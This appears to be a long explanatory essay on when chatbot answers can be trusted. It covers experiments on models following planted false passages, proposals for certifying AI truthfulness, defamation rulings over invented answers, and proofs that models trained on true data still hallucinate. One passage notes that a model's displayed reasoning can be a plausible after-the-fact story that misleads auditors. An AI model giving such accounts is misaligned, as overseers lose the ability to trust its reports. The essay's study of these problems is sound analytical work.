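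The models in this study had at most 32 billion parameters, and the researchers planted the false statements instead of letting the models search. Commercial assistants may behave more consistently. But if the wording of a question can determine whether a model follows its memory or the text it was given, a developer who tests only one form of prompt can't establish that a system is faithful to its documents.

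Replacing the single false sentence with a fluent false passage of about 120 tokens also made the false answer more likely in all 31 models. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, report that models almost inevitably follow a coherent false passage. They developed a way to steer a model towards either its memory or the passage by adjusting a few of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. It worked well in both directions. But someone has to choose the direction, and the method cannot determine whether the memory or the passage is true.

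Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, used real web documents instead of invented passages. They collected 920 pairs of documents that gave opposite answers to yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight, and used scientific evidence to decide which answer was right. They then gave models one document, both or neither. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from three of the models, including Meditron3-8B, which its developers had trained further on medical text.

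| Model | No document | Correct document | False document | Both, correct one first | Both, false one first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

A correct document helped all three models, but for two of them a false document did more harm than the correct one did good. The right answer was "no" in 73.5% of cases, so a program that always answered "no" would have beaten all three when they had only the false document. But Zhang and his coauthors had told the models to answer from the documents, so the models made some of these errors because they followed that instruction, not because they failed to recognise a falsehood.

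The results with both documents are more troubling, because GPT-4o's accuracy was 13 points lower when the false document came first, even though the evidence was the same. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may weigh conflicting documents better. In a real product, though, the search software determines the order of the passages, and the reader doesn't see how that order affected the answer. The answer can include a working link whichever document the model follows.

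### When there is no correct answer to check against

Abstention scores and conformal cut-offs both need questions with known answers, but many people ask chatbots for recommendations, which often have no answer key. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) propose judging a recommendation by how much the circumstances can change before the model recommends something else. They call the breadth of support for a recommendation its "epistemic warrant" and estimate it with four levels of tests.

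Suppose a shopkeeper asks whether to lease or buy a delivery van, and the model recommends leasing. The tests first repeat the question several times, then change details that shouldn't matter, such as which option comes first. If the model switches to buying at either level, its recommendation has no warrant. Next, the tests make the situation more specific, for instance by adding that the shopkeeper drives very long distances. A recommendation that changes at this level has conditional warrant, because it depends on facts she didn't mention. Finally, the tests move to broader or related situations, such as whether small businesses in general should lease their vehicles. A recommendation that changes only at this level has basic warrant, and one that never changes has strong warrant.

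Vardi and Sedoc automated this process, using a second language model to write the variations. They tested it on 40 choices that experts had already sorted into the four categories. For all six models, the average warrant stayed level or rose with each step up the experts' categories, and the upward trend was statistically clear for five. In a separate set of 100 choices, people agreed with one another more often about recommendations that had stronger warrant in the tests. This held for all seven models in that comparison and was statistically significant for six. The test results also helped explain how much people agreed, even after accounting for the models' stated confidence.

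People can agree and still be wrong, though, and their agreement may be weaker evidence here than it looks, because models learn from what people write. A widespread prejudice could lead both the people and the model to favour the same option. The model could then give the same bad recommendation in every variation and still receive the highest category. Vardi and Sedoc base their idea partly on the philosophical notion of safety, which requires a belief to remain true when circumstances change slightly, but their tests measure only whether the model keeps making the same recommendation.

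Failing the tests is therefore more informative than passing them. If a model recommends leasing when that option comes first and buying when the order is reversed, the shopkeeper has good reason to ignore its advice. She can discover this without knowing anything about vans, by asking again with the options swapped. Most readers can't run the full set of tests, which takes many queries and carefully chosen variations. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that the category can depend on which model and which version of the tests someone uses, so a reader who sees only the category also has to trust whoever ran the tests.

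## The view that independent institutions must vouch for the system

Most readers will never test a chatbot, and they can't tell whether others have tested it well. The fifth view is that independent institutions should therefore examine the system and tell the public when to rely on it. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) make a philosophical case for this view in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*. They start from computational reliabilism, the theory that a reliable computer process can justify belief in its results, and argue that it pays too little attention to the people who use those results.

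### Reliability depends on the user

A computer's output leads to a belief only when someone interprets it, and people interpret it differently. Schmidt and Blatt's example is KIARA, a German project to develop a robot that police could send into a suspected bomb laboratory. The robot's software might label an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator could easily conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the software's weaknesses would be more cautious.

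As Iizuka's formula showed, people who can spot a system's errors have a larger share of true beliefs than people who accept everything it produces. Testing the robot alone therefore can't establish how reliable its operators' beliefs will be. Most benchmark scores for language models have the same limitation because they measure the model's errors, not its readers' false beliefs.

### The required level rises with the stakes

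Schmidt and Blatt also complain that computational reliabilists don't explain how often a process has to be right to count as reliable. They think the answer depends on how bad a mistake would be, and give a well-known pair of cases. A driver with a cheque to pay in sees long queues at the bank on Friday and goes home, remembering that it opens on Saturdays. She is right, but the opening hours could have changed. If paying in the cheque late would mean only a small fine, many people would say she knew the bank would be open. If a late payment would be disastrous, they would say she didn't know and should have checked.

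Philosophers call this effect of practical stakes on knowledge "pragmatic encroachment", and many reject it. They can reply that the driver has the same evidence in both cases, and so knows the same things, but still accept that she needs better evidence before acting when more is at stake. Kalai and his coauthors' scoring rule works the same way, except that here the reader's circumstances determine the penalty. If acting on a false answer would harm her 99 times as much as acting on a true one would benefit her, she needs to be more than 99% sure.

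A single pass mark for a general chatbot would therefore be either too low for questions about a child's medicine or needlessly high for pub quiz questions. Certifiers would also have to distinguish kinds of error, since missing a dangerous drug interaction is usually worse than warning about a harmless one.

### Why this leads to certification

In Goldman's theory, a process can justify a belief even if nobody knows the process is reliable. Schmidt and Blatt want a theory that can guide action, so they require people to have reasons for thinking a process is reliable. People who work closely with KIARA's developers and operators may have such reasons. Most others have to rely on experts, and laypeople find it hard to pick good ones. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that society needs certifiers, institutions that assess systems against recognised standards and whose work is scrutinised by other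 experts.

They think certifiers need more than test results. Developers would also have to give certifiers a "construction model", which lists the system's main parts and how they interact, the important design choices, the problems developers foresee and what they have done about them. For instance, KIARA's radiation map is designed to detect radiation from solid objects, but a contaminated laboratory may contain other sources. A certifier has to know this and check that operators learn it in training. In some cases, Schmidt and Blatt would add something like a clinical trial.

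A police force can train everyone who operates its robot, but nobody trains the general public to use a chatbot. A certifier could instead recruit ordinary people, have them ask the chatbot about drug interactions, and record what they believe afterwards. That would measure the reliability Schmidt and Blatt care about, but only for questions about drug interactions and for people like those recruited.

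Some philosophers doubt that people should defer to systems nobody can explain. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) discusses Amber Ross's reply that laypeople justifiably defer to experts whose reasoning they can't follow. Ross allows deference to an opaque system only if, among other things, no transparent system could practically do the task. That may rule out asking a chatbot about two common medicines when an ordinary reference database would answer the question. Her conditions are minimal and don't require evidence that the system is right, so someone still has to supply that evidence.

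### The proposal to certify truthfulness

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed institutions of this kind a year before ChatGPT appeared. They needed a standard that outsiders could check. They rejected a rule against harmful falsehoods because tracing harm back to a statement is difficult and expensive. They also rejected a rule that a system may state only what it believes, because it is unclear what belief means for a machine. Developers who rewarded a system for stating a falsehood might also lead it to believe the falsehood, and it would then pass the test.

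They proposed comparing statements with the facts instead. Since no system can always be right, they would prohibit only "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. An invented birthday would probably count if comparable systems could tell that they didn't know the real date. The standard would become stricter as systems improved, but it would excuse errors that no system could yet catch, which readers can't catch either.

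Evans and his coauthors describe two kinds of institution. Certifiers would examine a system before release, and adjudicators would rule on statements that people challenged afterwards. A certifier that wants to be 95% sure a system states fewer than one negligent falsehood per 1,000 answers must check about 3,000 answers, even if it finds no such falsehoods. This is because a system with exactly that error rate has a 5% chance of giving 3,000 answers without one (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The test questions must also resemble those people will really ask.

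Adjudicators deal with real conversations, but a reader who can't check an answer won't know when to complain. Evans and his coauthors therefore suggest that evaluators search a new system's first few hundred conversations for falsehoods, with the users' consent. To keep costs down, software could handle most challenges by predicting what a thorough investigation would find, and expert panels or juries could investigate a few in full.

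Five years later, the proposal seems to have influenced research more than institutions. Evans helped create TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly, and later researchers have adopted the paper's idea of truthfulness. But no certifier or adjudicator with the powers the paper describes oversees the leading assistants.

### Google DeepMind's framework

A recent paper from Google, whose own products such institutions would examine, builds on *Truthful AI*. Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to meet agreed thresholds of competence in a field before developers deploy them widely as authorities in it. Experts would supervise the tests, including some designed to make the system fail. A competent system would have to distinguish established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, and recognise a scientific consensus even when a vocal fringe disputes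 it. Other tests would check whether it keeps its knowledge consistent as events happen. For example, a system that learns of a new pope should also update what it tells people about the views of the Catholic Church.

Marchal and her coauthors expect errors to remain, so they also want claims to be open to refutation. On request, a system should explain which evidence and tools it used, how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence, and what would make its conclusion false. Someone could then find the faulty step without redoing the whole inquiry. But the reasoning that current models display can, as they acknowledge, be a plausible story about an answer the model had already reached, and such a story would mislead an auditor.

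Finally, they want records of provenance. Each AI system would carry a cryptographic credential identifying its developer and version, and would sign what it produces. A valid signature proves where a statement came from, but not that it is true. When one system queries another, both would log the exchange so that investigators could trace an error to its origin. These records could also enable surveillance, a risk the paper acknowledges.

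The framework is most useful as a list of what a certifier would need to see. It doesn't set numerical thresholds or name a body to enforce them.

### How people rely on other sources without checking them

People already trust many statements they can't verify. The table compares the arrangements behind three familiar sources, using American rules for the first two.

| Source | Standard | Inspection | Correction | Penalties |
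|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug label | Evidence from controlled trials | The Food and Drug Administration reviews the evidence and wording before sale | Reports of side effects lead to new warnings | Recalls, lawsuits, prosecution |
| Audited accounts | Accounting rules | An outside firm examines records and samples transactions | The company restates wrong figures | Fines, lawsuits, prison for fraud |
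| Wikipedia | Published sources for claims that people may challenge | Volunteers review most changes after they appear | Anyone can edit, and old versions stay visible | Administrators block accounts and lock pages |

Inspection before sale is the main reason drug labels can be trusted, because a company can't sell a new medicine until it has shown that the medicine works. But trials before sale can miss dangers. The painkiller Vioxx passed inspection in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

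Auditors check only a sample of a company's transactions, so penalties matter more for accounts. Executives who sign false figures can go to prison, which gives them a reason to get the figures right even where no auditor looks.

Wikipedia has almost no inspection before publication and only weak penalties, so it relies on readers and editors to correct errors after publication. In 2005 somebody added a false claim to the biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler, linking him to the Kennedy assassinations. The claim stayed up for about four months, until people who knew him noticed it. Popular articles have many more readers who can spot an error.

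A chatbot's mistakes are harder to correct in this way. Every reader of a Wikipedia article sees the same text, so one knowledgeable reader can fix it for everyone. A chatbot writes a new answer for each person, and the only person who sees a false answer may not be able to tell that it's false. Even if someone reports it, the developer can't just edit the sentence, as a Wikipedia volunteer can. The developer may have to retrain the model or add a filter, and then check whether the error returns when people word the question differently.

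If a chatbot answered only from an approved set of drug labels, its users could get much of the protection that the labels already provide. Inspectors would still have to check that it reported the labels correctly, but they wouldn't have to establish the medical facts again.

### What exists for AI in 2026

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main international standard for certifying AI companies. An outside auditor checks that the company has a system for managing AI, with assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and procedures for handling problems. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certificate. The certificate covers how a company manages its work, not whether its models' answers are true. A company could follow its procedures perfectly and still sell a chatbot that is wrong a third of the time, provided it had assessed and accepted that risk.

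Outside organisations also test leading models. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, looks mainly for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and for signs that a model might evade control. Other groups measure how often assistants' answers are false, as a later section describes, but they publish findings and don't certify products.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to drug regulation. Before selling a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, a provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. These include an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. For most of the uses the Act lists, providers may carry out this assessment themselves. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the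 high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

These duties will cover accuracy at a specific task. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because people ask it factual questions. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, including the public summary of training data and technical documentation for regulators. Schmidt and Blatt see the technical documentation as a counterpart of their construction model, but it describes the AI model and doesn't certify that the model's answers are true.

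### Courts and false statements

Courts rule on whether particular answers are true, but only after someone has sued. *Walters v. OpenAI* began when the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT falsely reported that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Riehl established within 90 minutes that this was wrong, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI.

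The law professor Eric Goldman (2025) sets out the court's three grounds in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who knew that ChatGPT invented things and had seen repeated warnings, wouldn't have taken the answer as fact without checking it. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. He also admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

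The ruling on fault shows why an agreed standard matters. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing it would make mistakes. The court replied that this reasoning would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. To prove negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he offered none. Eric Goldman observes that a company as dominant as OpenAI in effect sets the industry's standard and will probably always meet it. An independent standard would give courts something else to measure the company against.

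The ruling on warnings is a problem for anyone who wants to use a chatbot as a reference work. It protects the company because sensible users know they have to check the answers, but that doesn't help readers who can't check them. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that courts will keep giving warnings so much weight as people come to trust AI more.

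A court in Munich has already rejected a similar defence. According to Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, Google's AI Overview had linked two publishing companies to fraud and subscription traps by confusing them with disreputable companies. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges found that the overview was Google's own statement, made sense on its own and gave no sign that it might be unreliable. They ordered Google to stop spreading the claims, and Google said it would appeal. Connor dates the ruling to 12 June 2026, but Zeller, in *German Court Rules That Google Is Liable for False Statements*, gives 28 May.

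In *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, Forrester (2026) reports that two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. He attributes errors in these answers to the system confusing one person or company with another, which can produce a false answer from true facts. Certifying the underlying documents would not prevent this confusion.

In the United States, the activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over false claims by its earlier chatbot, Bard, that he had committed sexual assault and other crimes. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a Delaware judge let the case proceed on 24 July. Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, and says the chatbot told him so. The judge called the theory sensational but wouldn't dismiss it before the parties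 had exchanged evidence. The chatbot could have made up this account of its own programming too, so the claim needs support from Google's records.

American public figures such as Starbuck must prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. In Walters's case, OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucinations were enough to defeat that charge.

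Defamation law protects people from false statements about them, but it doesn't protect readers who believe those statements. Someone who took a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice would need a different kind of claim, like the one brought by the passenger who relied on Air Canada's chatbot. A wrong date for a medieval battle gives nobody grounds to sue. Liability therefore gives companies a reason to prevent some false answers, especially about living people and their own services, but much less reason to get obscure facts right.

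### Insurance and warranties

Companies that face such claims may want insurance. An insurer could serve as a certifier, since it would lose money if it overestimated a system's reliability. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes insurers, along with courts and regulators, as making businesses pay for answers that their chatbots invent. Some insurers would rather not take on the risk, and Claims Journal has reported growing interest in excluding AI from ordinary policies.

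A few insurers sell special cover. In 2025 the company Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London for businesses whose AI tools perform worse than expected. It could pay out if, for example, a chatbot's rate of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%. The policy therefore concerns the truth of answers, but it insures against a decline in accuracy. A chatbot that had always been right 60% of the time would not have declined. The money also goes to the business, not to the customers it misinformed.

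A warranty for readers would be more useful to them. A provider might promise to compensate anyone harmed by a false answer about drug interactions. That promise would give some assurance even to a reader who knew nothing about how the chatbot worked, because a provider whose chatbot made many errors couldn't afford to keep it. But the reader would have to discover the error before she could claim compensation.

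### Who certifies the certifier?

A reader who can't judge a chatbot probably can't judge its certifier either. If another body supervised the certifier, the reader would have to judge that body too, just as Durán and Formanek's checks on simulations each needed a further check. Schmidt and Blatt answer that certifiers need constant outside scrutiny, so they limit their argument to liberal democracies, where people are free to expose misconduct.

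The collapse of the German payments company Wirecard supports this answer and also shows how badly official checks can fail. Ernst & Young approved its accounts for years. When the *Financial Times* reported signs of fraud, the German financial regulator filed a criminal complaint against its journalists. In 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion on its books probably didn't exist. People outside the official system found the fraud that the auditor and the regulator had missed.

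Developers would probably pay their own certifiers, as companies pay their auditors, and a certifier that refuses to approve a developer's system may lose that customer. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had their work spot-checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within pollution limits. AI developers could pay into a similar fund. The spot checks worked because a second team could measure the same chimney, so AI certifiers would need to keep their test questions and the system's answers for others to mark again.

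A developer could also submit one system for certification and deploy another. Evans and his coauthors know of no general technical way for users to verify what software is running on a company's computers. They suggest trusted hardware or, failing that, occasional audits, with severe penalties including loss of the certificate. Even an honest developer updates its models often, and a chatbot that searches the web can give different answers from one day to the next without any change to the model. Certificates would therefore have to expire quickly, and certifiers would have to keep testing the live product.

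### Who decides what is true?

Certifiers need to know which answers are correct, and on some subjects people don't agree. Evans and his coauthors note that a strict standard might forbid a system to say confidently whether God exists. They suggest separate certificates, with the strictest for systems that largely avoid controversial subjects and a looser one for systems that discuss them with suitable caveats. They would also let systems propose unconventional theories if these were presented as theories. Adjudicators would not be closely bound by earlier rulings.

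Those precautions matter even for scientific questions. In March 2020 the World Health Organization stated as fact that COVID-19 was not airborne, but it later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. A certifier that relied on the WHO's original position would have penalised a chatbot for answering correctly. Certifiers could reduce this danger by marking such questions as unsettled, but someone must first recognise that they are, and the WHO, the leading authority, had not done so in March 2020.

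Governments may also want to control which answers count as correct. Evans and his coauthors warn that politicians could capture the certifiers and use them for censorship or propaganda. They point out that the damage would be limited because a rule for AI would leave people free to say what they like. That protection weakens as more people get their information from AI.

China already requires official approval for many chatbots. Since August 2023, providers of public services that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register. The same rules require providers to make their output more accurate and to uphold "core socialist values". These requirements conflict on questions such as how many people the army killed around Tiananmen Square in 1989. A chatbot can refuse to answer that question and keep its approval.

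## Would errors remain if every training document were true?

Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that models trained only on true documents still produce false answers about some kinds of fact. Sound training data are therefore not enough reason to trust a model about those facts. When they released a first version of the proof in 2023, people mostly blamed hallucinations on false or outdated training data.

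The proof assumes ideal conditions, in which every training document is true and contains at most one fact, the world never changes, and the model isn't asked anything, so it just produces statements like those in its training data. One example is a sentence about a woman called Alexa Wilkins eating a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. If the training data don't include this lunch, nothing else in them can settle whether it happened. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary. Facts such as 572 < 120,523 are systematic, because a model can learn the rules that make them true and apply them to numbers that weren't in its training data.

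A model that predicts text well has to give some probability to descriptions of lunches it wasn't trained on, because new documents will describe new lunches. This is useful in a phone keyboard, which can suggest "sandwich" after "tuna" without any record of what anyone ate. But if the same model generates a description of a new lunch, it will almost certainly be false, because the lunches that could have happened far outnumber those that did.

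Kalai and Vempala proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

The small terms shrink as the training set grows and as false statements outnumber true ones. The result also requires that the training data give no reason to think one unseen statement is more likely than another. If half of the posts about people's lunches appear only once in the training data, about half of the lunches a calibrated model describes will be invented.

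### Judging statements and producing them

Kalai and colleagues, with Vempala among them, gave a more general proof in 2025. They showed that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from false ones. The proof uses these symbols:

- V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each.
- p is the distribution of the training text, which contains only valid statements.
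- p̂ is the distribution of the model's output, and err is the probability that the model produces a statement from E.

Now imagine a test in which half the statements come from p and half are random picks from E. The model can serve as a judge in this test. It accepts a statement if its probability of producing that statement is above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. The share of the test that it misjudges is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The theorem is

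err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the gap between how often the model produces the accepted statements and how often they occur in the training distribution.

The judge can go wrong by accepting false statements. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, since half the test consists of random picks from E. But the judge accepts a statement only if the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is twice that share. The model therefore produces the falsehoods the judge accepts at least twice as often as they appear in the test.

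The judge can also reject valid statements. Suppose the rejected valid statements make up a share r of the training distribution, and so r/2 of the test. By the definition of δ, the model produces rejected statements, valid or false, with a probability of at least r − δ. At most |V|/|E| of the model's output can be both rejected and valid, because the model gives each rejected statement a probability of at most 1/|E| and there are |V| valid statements. At least r − δ − |V|/|E| of the output must therefore be false. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

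Suppose the model misclassifies 10% of the test, there are 364 false statements for every valid one, and δ is 1%. Then at least 20% − 0.3% − 1% = 18.7% of its output is false.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the accepted statements make up 70% of the training text but only 60% of the model's output, the model would fit the text better if all their probabilities were raised by the same factor, and pretraining adjusts the model to improve that fit. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The proof holds regardless of how the model works internally and whether it produces text one word at a time.

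### Facts seen once

Birthdays show why some statements are impossible to judge. Suppose that a person's birthday is equally likely to be any of 365 dates, that the training data never mention it, and that the model accepts k of those dates as correct. The chance that it rejects the true date is 1 − k/365, and the share of false dates it accepts is k/365 on average. The test gives these two mistakes equal weight, so the model misjudges half of the test items about her on average, whatever k is. The theorem doubles this rate, which implies that the error rate is at least the share of birthday questions about people whose birthdays are missing from the training data, minus the corrections.

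Nobody can count missing people directly, but a method from Alan Turing, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates their share. Take one birthday statement at random out of the N in the training data. The chance that the remaining ones don't mention that person is exactly the share of statements about people who appear once. A new statement from the same source is in nearly the same position, so it has about the same chance of concerning someone new. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, or sr. Their result for arbitrary facts is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

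err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for a birthday. The 2 is there because each question has two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know".

Suppose the training data contain a billion birthday statements, and 200 million of them concern people who appear only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. The second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point, so a perfectly calibrated base model must get at least 18.9% of birthdays wrong. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to almost 12 points and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls to about 8%. The simple rule that 20% singletons mean at least 20% errors is therefore close to accurate only when the dataset is large.

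A calibrated model doesn't have to do much worse than this. Kalai and colleagues describe one that memorises every birthday it has seen and picks a random date for everyone else. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate, but it is right about the people who appear once. All its errors concern people who never appear, and the singletons only indicate how many of those people there are.

The 20% figure also depends on people asking about birthdays in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. If they ask about obscure people more often, they will get more wrong answers.

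The first version of the proof left out abstention. The later version allows a model to answer "I don't know", but a calibrated model gives that answer only about as often as its training text does, and people rarely write online that they don't know a stranger's birthday. Real training data also contain falsehoods, which would probably raise the error rate further.

### Experiments that vary the repetition

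Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on data they controlled. They started with bigram models, simple language models that choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 entries from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. All the entries were true, but they varied how often they repeated each one.

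The models produced almost no false entries when almost every entry appeared several times, but about half of their output was false when every entry appeared once. The bound allows a rate this low because the models also became less calibrated as repetition fell. Some of the errors probably have nothing to do with missing facts, since a model that uses only the previous step can easily attach the right director to the wrong year.

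They then changed the calibration without changing the share of facts seen only once. Giving extra weight to 312 of 5,000 training examples halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Giving the same extra weight to all 5,000 had no effect, since it left their proportions unchanged.

The researchers also fine-tuned four small models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on invented biographies. In one experiment with T5-Small, about 28% of the facts appeared once. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training cut hallucinations by about 40%. The model's accuracy on direct questions stayed the same, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it slowly.

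This does not yet show how to make commercial models hallucinate less. The GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, hallucinated more when facts were repeated at the end of training and 8–10% less when they were repeated at the start. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too readily, which would be of little help to a reader who asks about somebody else.

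Still, in the film experiment, the share of false output rose from almost nothing to about half even though every training entry was true. Developers can affect this share without making any document more or less true. Most of them remove duplicates, which leaves more facts that appear only once.

### Statements that go beyond the training data

Miao and Kearns reduced hallucinations by making their models less calibrated, but Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration altogether isn't enough to get rid of hallucinations. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements missing from its training data. When all the training data are true, only a model that innovates can produce falsehoods, and they prove that it almost certainly will.

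Suppose there are a billion statements a model hasn't seen, at most a million of them are true, and nothing in the training data makes one likelier than another. Then any new statement has at most a one in a thousand chance of being true. If the model spreads its output over many new statements, most will be false because most of the available ones are. If it concentrates on a few, it will almost certainly have picked false ones. More exactly, with a probability of at least 1 − d,

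false share of output ≥ new share of output × (1 − K/(d·|U|))

where K is the largest possible number of facts and |U| is the number of unseen statements. In this example, setting d at 1% means that with 99% probability, at least nine tenths of the model's new output is false.

This result also bears on whether more data would solve the problem. One version of Kalai and Vempala's bound had a correction that grew with the number of documents, so it did not rule out that a large enough collection could end hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bound has no such correction. More documents can leave fewer facts unseen, but as long as the model keeps producing new arbitrary statements, most of those statements will be false.

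In this framework, a statement is true if it belongs to the source of the training data. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a correct statement that never occurs in Wikipedia would count as a hallucination. Das and Srivastava's experiment tested whether text was coherent, not whether it was true. They trained small models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked people and language models whether each output could be a review. The share of outputs that failed closely followed the share that was new.

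The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely is more reasonable for birthdays than for chemistry. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that discovery would be practically impossible if this assumption held. They assume instead that the training data partly support some unseen statements. If each of these has a 20% to 50% chance of being true, a model that states them will produce, on average, one to four falsehoods for every new truth.

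They tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, using test answers published after the models' training data ended. Models trained on data with a larger share of facts that appeared only once made more correct predictions. Rare facts may therefore help a model produce truths that were absent from its training data, as well as indicate how many falsehoods to expect. A chemist can test the proposals in a laboratory, but a reader who can't check them can't tell the discoveries from the mistakes, so an assistant that is useful to the chemist may be a bad reference work for that reader.

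### What escapes the bound

Kalai and Vempala write that their result shouldn't be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. The easiest way for a model to avoid it is to abstain. If the training text in the earlier example with 20% singletons contains no abstentions, a model could give the right birthday for everyone it has read about and say "I don't know" for everyone else. It would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated because it would never produce the 20% of true birthday statements that concern new people. δ would therefore be about 20%, which cancels the singleton rate in the bound.

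If a model abstains when it doesn't know a fact, it avoids stating a falsehood, but the user still doesn't get the fact. When someone asks for a birthday that wasn't in the training data, the model can either abstain or guess, and a guess will be right about once in 365 times. True documents alone can't teach a base model to abstain, because they rarely contain examples of abstention. Developers have to add this behavior through post-training or software outside the model, and the scoring rules discussed earlier affect whether they do.

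Systematic facts also escape this kind of error, although models get some of them wrong for other reasons. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3, and other assistants gave answers as high as 7. Models receive this word in pieces such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters, which makes counting harder. More true documents about spelling would not necessarily fix that, but a better model did. The same company's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

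A model's design can make errors certain. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so a trigram model makes the same predictions for both and can't match "her mind" to the first and "his mind" to the second. Kalai and colleagues prove that such a model must be wrong at least half the time on this pair.

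Facts that appear many times in the training data are the remaining exception. Kalai and Vempala give references to books and articles as an example. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so even a paper nobody cites tends to appear on several web pages. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason for a model to invent references, though a model might still lack the capacity to store so many.

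### Ten times the parameters or ten times the literature

Models invent references, and Smith and colleagues measured how much this depends on the size of the model and the coverage of the topic. The 38 models they tested produced 8,913 references. The S-shaped formula given earlier explains 60% of the variation in quality, with model size accounting for 42 percentage points and the number of scholarly works on the topic for the other 18. Within a single family of models, these two factors explain between 74% and 94% of the variation.

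The constants in the formula make it possible to compare the two. A tenfold increase in parameters adds 1.48 to the total inside the S-shaped curve, and a tenfold increase in literature adds 0.46. What this does to the score depends on the starting point:

| Starting score | With ten times the parameters | With ten times the literature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
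| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Making a model ten times larger improves its performance on a topic about as much as having 1,650 times as much literature on that topic. Some topics do differ by that much. Smith and colleagues found about 1.2 million works on climate change and 32 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. By their formula, a model would have to be about 26 times larger to do as well on the second topic as the smaller model does on the first.

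DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model tested, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. The researchers estimate that raising the second score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters. Their published constants give about 33 trillion, which is still more than twenty times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Waiting for bigger models is therefore a slow way to get reliable answers on obscure subjects.

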